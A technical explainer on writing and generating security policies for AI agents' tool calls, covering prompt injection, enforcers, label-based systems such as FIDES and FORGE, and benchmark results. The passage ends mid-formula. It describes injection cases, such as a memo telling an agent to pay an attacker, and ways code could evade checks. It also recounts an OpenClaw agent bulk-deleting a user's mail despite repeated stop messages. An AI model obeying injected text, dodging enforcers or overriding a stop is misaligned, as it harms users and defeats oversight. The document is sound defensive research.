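# Writing and automatically generating security policies for AI agents' tool calls

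## What a security policy for an agent is, and who might write it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function in another program that, for example, searches a mailbox, writes a file or transfers money. The agent's security policy is the set of rules that determines which tool calls are allowed, which are blocked and which need a person's approval. For a program with a single purpose, the developer can usually list the necessary permissions in advance. That is much harder for general-purpose assistants such as Google's Gemini Spark or the open-source OpenClaw, which accept almost any kind of request and have access to a broad set of tools at once. It is not obvious who should write the rules for these assistants.

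### The loop, the attack and the enforcer

A control program, called the harness, surrounds the model. It sends the model the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as send_money(recipient, amount). The harness runs the function, adds the result to the record and queries the model again, until the model returns a final answer. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of this loop as

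aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here f is the model, p is the user's prompt, Trₜ₋₁ is the sequence of earlier actions and their results, and Mₜ is memory that persists between sessions. The ~ means the model samples its next action aₜ from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can produce different calls on different runs.

Everything to the right of the bar reaches the model as text, and language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). This makes prompt injection possible. An attacker hides instructions in untrusted data, meaning content an outsider could have written, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. Siu and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack in which the instruction comes from a source without authority to give it and the resulting action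 does not serve the user's task.

The usual remedy in computer security is least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. An over-permissive policy allows calls the task does not need, which an attacker can use, while an over-restrictive policy blocks calls the task does need, so the task fails.

The enforcer is a program outside the model that applies the policy by checking every tool call before it runs. Operating system designers call the same component a reference monitor. An injected instruction can change which calls the agent proposes, but it cannot change the enforcer's code. This protects the tools only if no call can reach them by another route. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on policies that a model writes for each task, lists this condition among its assumptions.

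Some enforcers also use labels, which are marks on data that record how much trust its source deserves or who may see it. If the harness labels an incoming email as untrusted, the enforcer can block any payment whose recipient came from that email, without having to interpret the text. Someone must first decide which label each source gets, and Tiffany and colleagues observe that existing label-based systems leave this to people.

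### Why an instruction to the model is not a policy

A user can also simply tell the agent what not to do. Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, did this with OpenClaw in February 2026, and Willison (2026) reproduced her posts about the result. She asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began to trash her mail in bulk. Her screenshot shows she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to kill the processes.

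Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, but she said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the conversation, emails and tool results all fill it. When the window is full, the harness compresses the older material and details disappear, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains. Yue said her instruction was one of them.

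The agent gave a different account. When asked afterwards whether it remembered the rule, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. That reply is weak evidence because Yue's question restated the rule, and a model that has just read a rule can apologize for breaking it whether or not the rule was in its context an hour earlier. The disagreement hardly matters for policy design, because no component outside the model held the rule, whether the instruction dropped out of the context or the model disregarded it.

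The agent then wrote the rule into a file called MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction, but the rule is still text that the model may not follow. A policy would put the same condition in the enforcer, which would block every deletion until Yue approved it, however full the context window was.

Even that is less simple than it sounds, because code outside the model is dependable only for the inputs its author foresaw. The screenshot shows the agent working through terminal commands, so the enforcer would have needed to recognise a deletion inside a command line. Tom's Hardware also reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw's code does respond to a plain "stop", but none of her messages in the screenshot consisted of that word alone.

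### One tool, two requests

Suppose a user has an agent with access to email and a bank account. On Monday the user writes "refund the person who sent me money last week", and on Tuesday "summarize my inbox" (both examples are from Tiffany and colleagues). The agent needs send_money for the refund but must not have it for the summary, because any of the emails could contain an injected instruction to pay the attacker.

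Somebody writes a fixed policy before deployment, and it applies to every task. Allowing send_money exposes the user to theft during the inbox summary, but blocking it makes the refund fail. A fixed policy could instead require the user's approval for every payment. That would be acceptable for both requests, but the user would have to make the decision each time.

The alternative is a per-task policy, also called a contextual policy, which is made for one request and then discarded. Its simplest form is an allowlist, a list of permitted tools with no limits on their arguments. For the summary, the allowlist would contain the tools that read mail, and for the refund, it would contain list_transactions and send_money. This prevents the theft on Tuesday, but on Monday the agent can still send any amount to any account. The request doesn't contain the correct recipient or amount, and the agent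 learns them only when it reads the transaction history, after the policy has been made. A tight policy for the refund therefore has to either refer to data that nobody has seen yet or change partway through the task.

Actions other than payments can also be either malicious or legitimate, depending on the situation. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined all 45 attacker goals in AgentDojo and in WASP, another set of prompt-injection tests, and found for each one an ordinary situation in which a user would want the same action. For example, moving $30,000 in transfers of under $10,000 looks like theft or laundering, but a home buyer with a daily transfer limit might move a down payment that way. One author constructed these scenarios by hand, so they show that legitimate versions exist but not how common they are. That is enough to show that an enforcer cannot recognise an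 attack from the action alone.

### Three test sets

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Together these four environments have 74 tools and 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a text file. Each environment also has attacker goals, 27 in total, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gave 629 security cases. The emails, files and web pages contain placeholders where the test inserts the attacker's text, so the agent reads it while working on the user's task. One function then checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Both are ordinary code, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model acting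 as judge. Utility is the share of tasks the agent completes, and the attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more places where an attacker can get in. It has ten agents for ten settings, including finance and e-commerce, with 50 tasks, 20 normal tools and 400 attack tools. The attacker's text can be in the user's prompt, a tool's response, the agent's stored memory or the system prompt, which is the text the developer puts at the start of every session. Attacks that combined several of these succeeded most often, at an average rate of 84.3% across 13 models. Attacks through tool responses alone averaged 27.6%.

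An ASB attack counts as a success when the agent uses a tool that the attacker added to its toolkit. The user's task never needs that tool, so any allowlist limited to the task's own tools will stop every attack in ASB, even if it puts no limits on their arguments. A good ASB score is therefore little evidence that a policy handles the refund problem.

Toolathlon has the hardest tasks of the three. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents 108 tasks across 32 real applications with 604 tools, and a typical task takes an agent around 20 turns. In one, the agent must find homework submissions in a mailbox, run each student's program, and enter grades in the course software, counting only the latest version from anyone who submitted twice. The requests are deliberately vague, as real ones are, so the agent has to work out the details from what it finds. This makes a policy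 harder to write, because the request does not list the calls the task will need.

Toolathlon measures capability and contains no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote one or two attacker goals for each task, 212 in total. Each goal targets the tools and data that the task itself uses. In a task that compiles interview feedback, for example, the attacker wants to change a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent has to write the feedback file to complete the task, so withholding the tool is not a workable defence.

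### Two ways to measure security

Most studies report the attack success rate, which is the share of planted attacks that succeed. This rate depends on the whole system, including the attacker's wording and the agent's competence as well as the policy. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, 45.8% of attacks succeeded if the message addressed it as "the model", and 23.7% if the same message addressed it as Claude. Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average attack success rate in ASB, at 19%, but it completed none of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, so it looks safe partly because it cannot carry out the attacker's tasks either.

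Tiffany and colleagues leave the model's behaviour out of the measurement. They suppose that the attacker already controls the agent completely and ask whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. With no policy the answer is always yes. With a policy they proceed in steps:

1. If the policy forbids a tool that the attack cannot do without, the attack fails.
2. If the policy permits the known sequence of calls for the attack, which AgentDojo supplies, the attack succeeds.
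3. Otherwise a second model receives the policy and the attacker's goal and searches for a permitted route. If it finds one, the attack succeeds.
4. People decide the cases that remain.

AgentDojo's results show how far the two measures can diverge. One defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested was a tool filter, in effect an early per-task allowlist: GPT-4o chose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%. But in 17% of cases, the tools required for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack, so a fully hijacked agent would succeed more than twice as often as the measured rate. The filter did not stop the attacks that failed in those cases. They failed because GPT-4o either did not follow the injected instructions or did not manage to complete them.

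The stricter measure assumes that the attacker had not influenced the model that produced the initial policy, so it cannot test whether this is true. When the search finds no route, the verdict also rests on human judgement rather than a proof. Some attacks involve no tool call, so no policy on tool calls can stop them. For example, one AgentDojo goal only asks the agent to output a certain sentence. Both measures need a measure of utility alongside them, because a policy that blocked every call would stop every attack that depends on one, but would also stop the user's work.

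### Five answers to who writes the policy

- Developers and security teams write a fixed policy before deployment, and the enforcer applies it to every task.
- A language model, the policy generator, drafts a per-task policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions before the agent starts work.
- A language model revises the policy while the agent works, as in one mode of the system Progent, where a model can rewrite the rules after a tool returns its result.
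- Users decide what their agents may do, either call by call or through standing rules, which are reusable decisions to allow a kind of action, to ask about it or never to permit it.
- Platforms, tool providers, developers and users each write the part of the policy that falls to them.

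## What a policy can say about tool calls and labeled data

The language of a policy limits how closely its rules can fit a task. The simplest policies are allowlists. More expressive languages also allow conditions on a call's arguments, on the labels of the data in those arguments, and on the agent's earlier calls. Each kind of condition lets the policy author exclude more harmful calls without blocking the task, but the author then has more to specify and can make more mistakes.

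### The refund at three levels

The request "refund the person who sent me money last week" shows how much the language matters. Take an invented bank account, purely as an illustration. It holds $500, and its history has three entries:

- Dana sent the user $40 last week.
- The user paid the landlord $300 last week.
- An attacker sent the user $1 this morning, with a memo telling the agent to pay $500 to the attacker's second account.

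The agent can call list_transactions(), send_money(recipient, amount) and forward_email(email, address). Four accounts can receive money: Dana's, the landlord's and two belonging to the attacker. With whole-dollar amounts up to $500, that makes 2,000 possible payments, and only one of them, $40 to Dana, is the refund the user requested. The agent could also forward any of the five emails in the user's mailbox to any of four addresses, which adds 20 possible forwards, none of them requested. If every unrequested payment or forward counts as harmful, an agent with no policy can make 2,019 different harmful calls.

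An allowlist for this task contains two tools:

```
allow list_transactions
allow send_money
```

It removes all 20 forwards but leaves all 1,999 wrong payments, including the one in the memo. A condition on the amount does better:

```
allow list_transactions
allow send_money when amount <= 100
```

This leaves 400 payments, 399 of them harmful. The author has to guess the limit, and a limit of $30 would block the refund. A rule that allowed only a payment of exactly $40 to Dana's account would leave no harmful call, but those values appear only in the transaction history.

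Labels remove some of the guesswork. The bank fills in the account number and amount of each transaction, while anyone who sends money can write the memo. Suppose the harness labels the bank's fields as trusted and the memo as untrusted:

```
allow list_transactions
allow send_money when amount <= 100
 and recipient is trusted and amount is trusted
```

The attacker's second account appears only in the memo, so no payment can reach it. The agent can still pay any of the other three accounts either $40 or $1, since $300 is over the limit. Five of these six possible payments are harmful, including two to the attacker's first account, whose number the bank recorded correctly when the $1 arrived. That number is labeled trusted because the bank vouches for it, whether or not the user wants to pay that account.

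The counts depend on the invented numbers and do not measure how likely an agent is to make any of these calls. The largest possible loss in a single payment also falls, from $500 under the allowlist to $100 and then $40.

### Conditions on arguments: Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a policy as a list of rules, each with the form

E t when { e₁, e₂, … }, fallback f

- E is the effect, either allow or forbid.
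- t is the name of the tool.
- Each eᵢ is a condition on the call's arguments, and the rule applies only if all its conditions hold. An author can compare values, test whether a value is in a list, match text against a pattern, look at an array's length or elements, and combine tests with "and", "or" and "not".
- f is the fallback, which determines what happens in place of a blocked call. It can end the run, ask the user to decide, or return an error message to the agent.

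Shi and colleagues use the error message by default. It contains the reason for the block and an instruction to try other tools or arguments, so the agent can continue the task after a blocked call.

A condition can refer only to constants and the call's arguments, so it can contain Dana's account number but cannot express "the account that sent money last week". The grammar also has no labels, so it cannot express the third refund policy above.

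The enforcer checks a call in five steps:

1. It collects the rules for the tool named in the call.
2. It puts the forbid rules before the allow rules.
3. It goes through them in that order, inserting the call's actual arguments into the conditions.
4. It stops at the first rule whose conditions all hold. If that is a forbid rule, the fallback replaces the call. If it is an allow rule, the call runs unchanged.
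5. If no rule applies, it blocks the call and uses a default fallback.

Suppose the user adds a rule to the $100 policy that forbids payments to the attacker's first account. A payment of $40 to that account matches the forbid rule, so the enforcer blocks it without reaching the allow rule. A payment of $40 to Dana matches only the allow rule and goes through. A payment of $400 to Dana matches neither rule, and the enforcer blocks it by default. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same policy always produces the same result for the same call.

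Shi and colleagues compared Progent with AgentDojo's tool filter, which is only an allowlist. The filter let more attacks succeed and reduced utility more than Progent did. They attribute both problems to the filter allowing or removing each tool as a whole, so it either removes a tool that the task needs or leaves the attacker free to choose the arguments. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of argument conditions, because Progent also allowed harmless read-only tools for every task and revised its policies during the run. But with revision turned off, the rate was still only 2.5%.

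### The same decision rule in Cedar

Progent combines rules much as some established software does. Amazon Web Services uses Cedar, an open-source language for authorization, which means deciding which users of an application may do what. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes policies with three parts. The effect is permit or forbid. The scope can restrict the principal (who is asking), the action and the resource. Optional conditions narrow the policy further.

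In one of their examples, a to-do list application has one policy that permits any user to create a list and another that forbids interns from doing so. When an intern tries to create a list, both policies apply and Cedar denies the request. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. This is logically the same as Progent's procedure, and in both languages the order of the rules makes no difference.

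In Cedar, a policy author can write a prohibition once, and no later permission can override it by accident. Cutler and colleagues used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that their model of Cedar lets prohibitions override permissions and denies requests by default. Work on the proofs exposed several bugs in the design.

Cedar differs from Progent in which facts a condition can use. The application supplies records about its users and resources, and Cedar looks up the relevant ones when a request arrives. A policy can therefore let users take any action on lists they own, without naming the users. For the refund, a bank could supply the set of accounts that sent the user money last week, and a policy could permit payments only to those accounts. Combined with the $100 limit, this policy would still allow 99 harmful payments for the invented account, all of them wrong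 amounts to Dana. The policy writer would not need to know Dana's account number in advance, but a developer would have to foresee that refunds need a record of recent senders.

According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a policy that raises an error during evaluation. Ignoring a broken permit policy can at worst block a legitimate request, but ignoring a broken forbid policy is more dangerous because a permit policy may then allow the call it was meant to prohibit. Cedar's optional validator catches most such errors before deployment by checking policies against a description of the application's data.

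Shi and colleagues consider existing policy languages, including Cedar, unsuited to the dynamic behaviour of agents. This is a fair objection to policies that stay the same while a task develops, but it doesn't apply to Cedar's rule for deciding a single call, which Progent shares. Cedar also has tools for comparing two policies, which matter once a policy starts to change.

### Conditions on labels: FIDES

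Argument conditions work best on short, structured values such as amounts and addresses, and are much weaker on free text. If a user asks an agent to summarize recent project emails and send the summary to a manager, a rule can restrict the recipient to the manager's address, but it cannot easily check whether the body also contains a confidential salary list. A policy can instead rely on a label that marks the body as containing confidential data.

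Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to data. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. FIDES also labels the decision to make a call: the decision is trusted only if the model made it without seeing untrusted data. They give two basic policies:

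- **Trusted action.** A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the decision and all the arguments are trusted.
- **Permitted flow.** A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is already entitled to read that data. If S is the set of permitted readers and R the set of recipients, the condition is R ⊆ S.

If an email is between the user, Alice and Bob, the permitted-flow policy allows the agent to send its contents to Bob but not to Carol. An injection could still make the agent email Bob, which would be a nuisance, but the message would reveal nothing he wasn't already allowed to read.

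The trusted-action policy is too strict for the project summary, because the message has to contain text from untrusted emails. Costa and colleagues allow a variant in which the decision to send the message and the choice of recipient must be trusted, but the message body need not be. An attacker's email can then corrupt the summary, for example by getting the summarizing model to leave it empty, but cannot change the recipient.

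Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write both policies in one form. A policy sets a maximum label π_f for the decision to call tool f and a maximum πᵢ for each argument. The call passes if

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

where ℓ is the actual label of the decision, ℓᵢ is the label of argument i, and ⊑ means "no more restricted than". Trusted data is less restricted than untrusted data, and data that more people may read is less restricted than data for a few. For the trusted-action policy, π_f requires trust and sets no limit on readers. For the permitted-flow policy, the maximum on the data being sent is the set of recipients.

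Kolluri and colleagues impose no condition on harmless tool calls. Consequential calls must satisfy a trusted-action policy, which requires the decision to make the call to come from a trusted request. A call that sends data out can satisfy either this policy or a second one, which requires that the recipients already be allowed to read the data. A user can therefore tell the agent to send a confidential document to a new lawyer, but once the model has seen untrusted text, it can send data only to people who may already read it.

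In the refund example, a condition on the decision can stop an attack that conditions on the arguments miss. The attacker's first account number is a trusted value, but a hijacked agent could have picked it because of the memo. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes the same point more generally: checking a value's origin is not enough, since untrusted text can influence which trusted value the agent picks. If the model has read the memo, FIDES blocks every payment, including the refund. If FIDES has hidden the memo from the model, the refund can go ahead, and any wrong payment would be the agent's own mistake.

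FIDES can also relax its trust requirement when untrusted data carries very little information. Suppose the user wants a calendar event if any recent email asks for a meeting. A separate model without tools reads the emails and returns only "yes" or "no". A policy may accept that answer even though its source is untrusted, because an attacker can influence only one bit. This seems reasonable for a calendar event, but less so for a payment, where one bit could decide whether the money leaves the account. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo experiments because most tasks did not need it.

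CaMeL, another label-based system, derives the sequence of operations from the user's request so that untrusted data cannot alter the program's flow, according to Shi and colleagues. Kolluri and colleagues note that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what tools return during the task, whereas FIDES lets the agent inspect untrusted data if it accepts tighter restrictions on its later calls.

### Who wrote the label conditions, and at what cost

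For the AgentDojo experiments, Costa and colleagues wrote three generic policies themselves, all built from the two basic conditions, so they did not need a new policy for each task. The data took more preparation because AgentDojo has no labels. They wrote wrapper functions that label whatever the tools return. They inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that other people may also have had legitimate access.

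They labeled untrusted data under more favourable conditions than a real deployment would have. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company deploying an agent doesn't know which fields attackers will use. If it labels an attacker-controlled field as trusted, the enforcer will apply the policy correctly and still let the attack through.

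With these labels and policies, FIDES stopped every attack, by the researchers' count. AgentDojo's automatic checks recorded three successful attacks, which the researchers removed after manual review. They make such corrections when, for example, the policy blocked a call but AgentDojo still counted it, or when the policy allows the call, such as a Slack message that leaks nothing. The result is stronger evidence that the enforcement mechanism works than that anyone can label a real company's data.

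The conditions also block some legitimate work. In many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to pay a bill. The file is untrusted, so the enforcer blocks the payment, and Costa and colleagues count most such failures as intended. Using GPT-4o, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, while an undefended agent completed 98.8%. The policies account for only part of the difference. With policy checks turned off, FIDES still completed only 65.0%, largely because GPT-4o had trouble working with data that the system hid from it.

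Coarse labels cause other failures. In one task the user wants a password reset link from the mailbox, but FIDES gives every email body the same untrusted label, so it cannot distinguish a trusted sender's link from any other. Costa and colleagues suggest that mail servers' sender authentication could support finer labels. They also see promise in labels and policies that vary with the request, but warn that relying on a model's judgement to set them could weaken the guarantees. Shi and colleagues, whose system competes with FIDES, list the need to label data sources in advance among FIDES's drawbacks.

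### Conditions on earlier calls

Even a correct payment can be harmful if the agent makes it twice. Every policy described so far would let the agent send Dana $40 again, because the second call is identical to the first. To prevent this, the enforcer has to record earlier calls and check new ones against them. Costa and colleagues consider this extension straightforward for FIDES.

### Tools that run code

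All these conditions work only if a tool's name and arguments show what the call will do. Those of send_money(recipient, amount) do, but run_python(source) takes a whole program as its only argument. If that program can reach the bank, one call can read the transaction history, pay the attacker and delete the evidence.

A policy could forbid any source text that contains "send_money", but a program can get around this by joining "send_" and "money" while it runs. Even if the policy also forbids that technique, the program could download further instructions and execute them. Permitting only exact source text that someone has reviewed would be safe, but agents write new programs for each task. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will ever make a given payment. Any checker that always gives an answer must therefore let some harmful programs through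 or reject some harmless ones.

The problem also arises outside Python. Santos-Grueiro lists shell commands, database queries, software patches and configuration files among the arguments that look like data but can change what a system does. His system, CXI, requires authorization for both the call and the exact effect of such an argument, for example a specific change to a code repository. In 400 test runs with coding agents, he observed no unauthorized effects and 231 safely completed tasks. CXI still needs a validator for each kind of effect to decide what is acceptable, and his security claim does not cover whether those validators are complete. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat an operation as unsafe if their descriptions of effects do not cover it and it might be irreversible.

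Labels offer some protection here, because the trusted-action policy can block any program that the model wrote after seeing untrusted text, whatever the program contains. But the policy cannot limit what a program does if the model wrote it before seeing any. If that program reads emails and makes payments based on them, both happen inside a single call, so the enforcer cannot check the payments separately.

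Changing the tool is often a better solution. Suppose the bank offers refund_transaction(transaction_id), which returns an incoming payment to its sender. The invented account has only two incoming payments, Dana's $40 and the attacker's $1. If a plain allowlist contains only this tool and list_transactions, the one harmful call left is refunding the attacker's $1. This restricts the agent more tightly than label conditions did with send_money, and the policy's author doesn't have to write any conditions. If the tool also rejects a second refund of the same transaction, it prevents the repeated payment.

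Someone has to build and maintain these narrow tools, and that is often not the person who writes the policy. If Summer Yue's agent had been given a delete_email(id) tool instead of terminal access, a rule requiring approval for deletions would have needed only the tool's name.

Some agents have to run code, such as the Toolathlon agent that grades homework by running the programs students submit. In these cases, developers can move the check to the operations the code performs. Shi and colleagues' definition of a tool covers this because it includes functions that generated code calls. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can reach the bank only through a send_money function, and the enforcer checks each call to that function. This works only if the sandbox blocks other routes to the bank, such as unrestricted network access.

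## The case for fixed rules written by developers and security teams

Many of the rules an organisation wants its agents to follow exist before any agent runs. An airline has rules for which bookings it will cancel, and a software company has rules for which checks its code must pass before release. Supporters of fixed policies want developers and security teams to turn these rules into code that the enforcer applies to every task.

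Much of the appeal of fixed rules is that the team writes them when no attacker's text is present. Colleagues have time to read the policy and test it against recorded runs, and with some policy languages they can prove that certain calls will never go through. After an incident, the team can find the rule that allowed the call and correct it for every later task. When a model writes a new policy for each request, usually nobody reads it before it takes effect. The drawback of fixed rules is that the team has to foresee what tasks will need, and much of the recent research tries to reduce that burden.

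### Rules over the record of past actions

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, an enforcer whose rules can refer to everything that has happened in a session. FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as an event and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Policy authors write in Datalog, a logic language from database research in which rules derive new facts from known ones. One of their policies stops an attacker from using the agent to email out secrets. In slightly shortened notation:

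```
tainted(X) :- untrusted_input(X).
tainted(X) :- depends_on(X, Y), tainted(Y).
secret(X)  :- sensitive_input(X).
secret(X)  :- depends_on(X, Y), secret(Y).
deny(X)    :- external_send(X), tainted(X), secret(X).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". Suppose a user asks for a summary of a vendor's document:

1. The agent reads the document, which contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The document is an untrusted input, so the first rule marks it as tainted.
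2. The agent follows the instruction and opens a confidential file. This is a sensitive input, so the third rule marks it as secret.
3. The agent tries to email the outside address. The model had both files in its context when it proposed the email, so the call depends on both, and the second and fourth rules pass both marks on to it.
4. The email is an external send with both marks. The last rule derives a denial, and FORGE blocks the call.

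If the agent had read only the confidential file, this policy would not block the email, because the user may have wanted to send that file. The second and fourth rules refer to themselves, so a mark can pass through any number of steps, including from one agent to another. Progent cannot express such rules because its conditions can test only the arguments of the current call.

The marks also spread further than necessary, because FORGE treats each message from the model as dependent on everything in the model's context. Once the agent has read both files, this policy blocks every external email it tries to send, even a harmless thank-you note.

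As in Cedar, a denial overrides any permission. Datalog always reaches a single answer on a finite set of facts. A team can also analyse a policy before deployment, for example to find contradictory rules or the conditions under which a payment would be allowed. These analyses can miss cases when rules refer to themselves.

FORGE guarantees that no call the policy denies will run, even if the model doesn't recognise an attack, provided that several assumptions hold. Every relevant action must pass through the enforcer, which an agent could bypass if its code opened a raw network connection. The recorded facts must also be correct. If a link is missing, the rules can't account for that influence, whereas a superfluous link can only cause extra blocks. The policy must also express what its author meant and prevent the agent from changing the policy or the enforcer.

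People who write policies can weaken this by letting a language model decide what is permitted, since a Datalog rule may call an outside function, including a model. In a demonstration with OpenClaw, one rule uses a model to check whether a reply to a manager reveals why someone is unavailable, such as a doctor's appointment. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this check can fail.

### What FORGE blocked, and what it cost

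The first test used GPT-4.1-mini, one attack and five trials per policy. With only an instruction not to leak data, the agent sent secret merger plans to the attacker all five times. With FORGE, the agent never sent them, and it completed a harmless version of the task every time.

A larger test used τ²-Bench, which simulates customers of an airline and a retailer. Some customers press for things the rules don't allow, such as cancelling a flight because of a social event. Palumbo and colleagues translated hundreds of lines of company rules from English into Datalog for FORGE to enforce. The agents could read the English rules whether or not FORGE was running. Averaged over Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, enforcement raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although Gemini did slightly worse with enforcement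 on both.

FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline runs, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68. As in Progent, a blocked agent receives the reason and can try again. Enforcement can improve utility in this setting because an agent that breaks the company's rules has often failed the task as well. FORGE also has a retail rule that locks an order against further changes after a cancellation, return or exchange. This rule handles the repeated payment, which conditions that check only a single call would miss.

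AgentDojo is a harder case for fixed rules, because its tasks vary more and often depend on untrusted data. Here Palumbo and colleagues wrote what they call a provenance policy, which checks where the values in a call came from:

- If untrusted data may have influenced a call that sends something out, the destination must come from the user's request or another trusted source.
- The user's request must ask for that kind of effect, such as a deletion or a cancellation.
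- For most effects, the user must have named the specific target, or the target must appear in records the operator maintains.

A rule can also allow a target that the user describes rather than names. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the enforcer itself finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the one the agent chose. If the agent lists the files again after the deletion, it will find a new largest file and could delete that too, so another rule blocks the call if the largest file in any listing so far is not the one the agent chose.

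The table gives the results with GPT-4o. In every row, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Enforcement | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

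The provenance policy completed almost twice as many tasks as the FIDES policy, with similar security. This is not a full test of FIDES, because the researchers ran its policy with AgentDojo's standard agent instead of the FIDES planner, which can hide untrusted data from the model. Fixed rules compare less favorably with the tool filter, an allowlist that a model wrote for each task. The filter let more attacks through than the provenance policy but completed 10.9 percentage points more of the tasks when there were no attacks.

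Most of the attacks still counted as successful under the provenance policy had no effect, because AgentDojo counted attempted calls even when FORGE had blocked them. Excluding these attacks lowers the attack success rate to 0.2%. The rest come from one attacker goal that needs no tool call.

### CapLite: rules from the tools' own descriptions

Writing a policy like this requires knowledge of each tool. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) replace most of that work with a few word lists. They designed the system for small models that run on local hardware, after finding that these models often let attacks through when they write their own policies.

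People write the following once, for all tools and tasks:

- A list of 14 verbs that indicate reading, such as "get" and "search", and 31 that indicate an effect, such as "send", "delete" and "pay".
- A list of words that mark an argument as free text, such as "body" and "subject".
- Rules for recognising dates, times, web addresses and arguments with a fixed set of options.

CapLite derives the policy from these lists and the tools' descriptions. A tool counts as read-only if the first verb in its name and the first verb in its description are both reading verbs. It counts as a write tool if either is an effect verb. CapLite blocks everything else, which would normally include a tool like run_python. It treats every argument in a write tool as an "authority" argument, one that determines whom or what the call affects, unless the argument is free text, a date, a time or a fixed option. Recipients,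 amounts and file identifiers are therefore authority arguments. Web addresses are too, even in read-only tools, because an attacker can smuggle data out through the address an agent visits.

The policy then applies to a request in four steps:

1. A model that sees only the request and the tool descriptions lists the write calls the task needs. It leaves placeholders for values it doesn't know. Nothing can add to this list later.
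2. The model reads whatever data it needs, using read-only tools.
3. The model fills each placeholder by choosing from values that ordinary code extracted from the data. It also writes any free text.
4. Before each write, ordinary code checks that every authority argument exactly matches something in the user's request. If no such value exists, CapLite asks the user to confirm one.

When the user writes "summarize my inbox", an injected email cannot cause a payment, because the list of write actions was complete before the agent opened the mailbox. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the model can plan a payment, but the user has to confirm the recipient's account number and the amount because the request contains neither. An attacker can still manipulate free text and dates, and could for instance get the agent to schedule a meeting on the wrong day.

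Xu and colleagues tested CapLite on AgentDojo with 15 open models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the researchers left out the one attacker goal that requires only a sentence in the answer, which CapLite doesn't prevent. The word lists classified all 74 AgentDojo tools correctly, including 50 from the three environments that the researchers had not used for development.

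Under attack, agents using CapLite completed only 29.0% of tasks, compared with 50.2% for undefended agents. The rules explain only part of this gap. On eight of the models, removing the final check raised task completion without attacks from 25.6% to 31.2%, still far below the undefended 47.2%, and let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed. Small models often failed to list a write that the task needed, and a fixed list cannot repeat or skip steps depending on what the agent finds. Requests for confirmation accounted for 8% to 12% of failures because nobody answered them in the tests. A real user could answer, but that would move part of the decision from the developer to the user.

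### Models as drafters

A team can also have a model draft a fixed policy. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the tool specifications, records of harmless tasks and records of attacks. The model proposes rules and revises them over several rounds. An administrator reviews the result, and the policy does not change after deployment.

The rules refer to a fixed set of facts about each call, which ActGov calls records. One record holds whether the call sends data out, and another holds whether an argument came from the user or from injected text. Each record has finitely many possible values, so a solver called Z3 can search through all their combinations. For a safety requirement A, which ActGov calls an invariant, it looks for a case where

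Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

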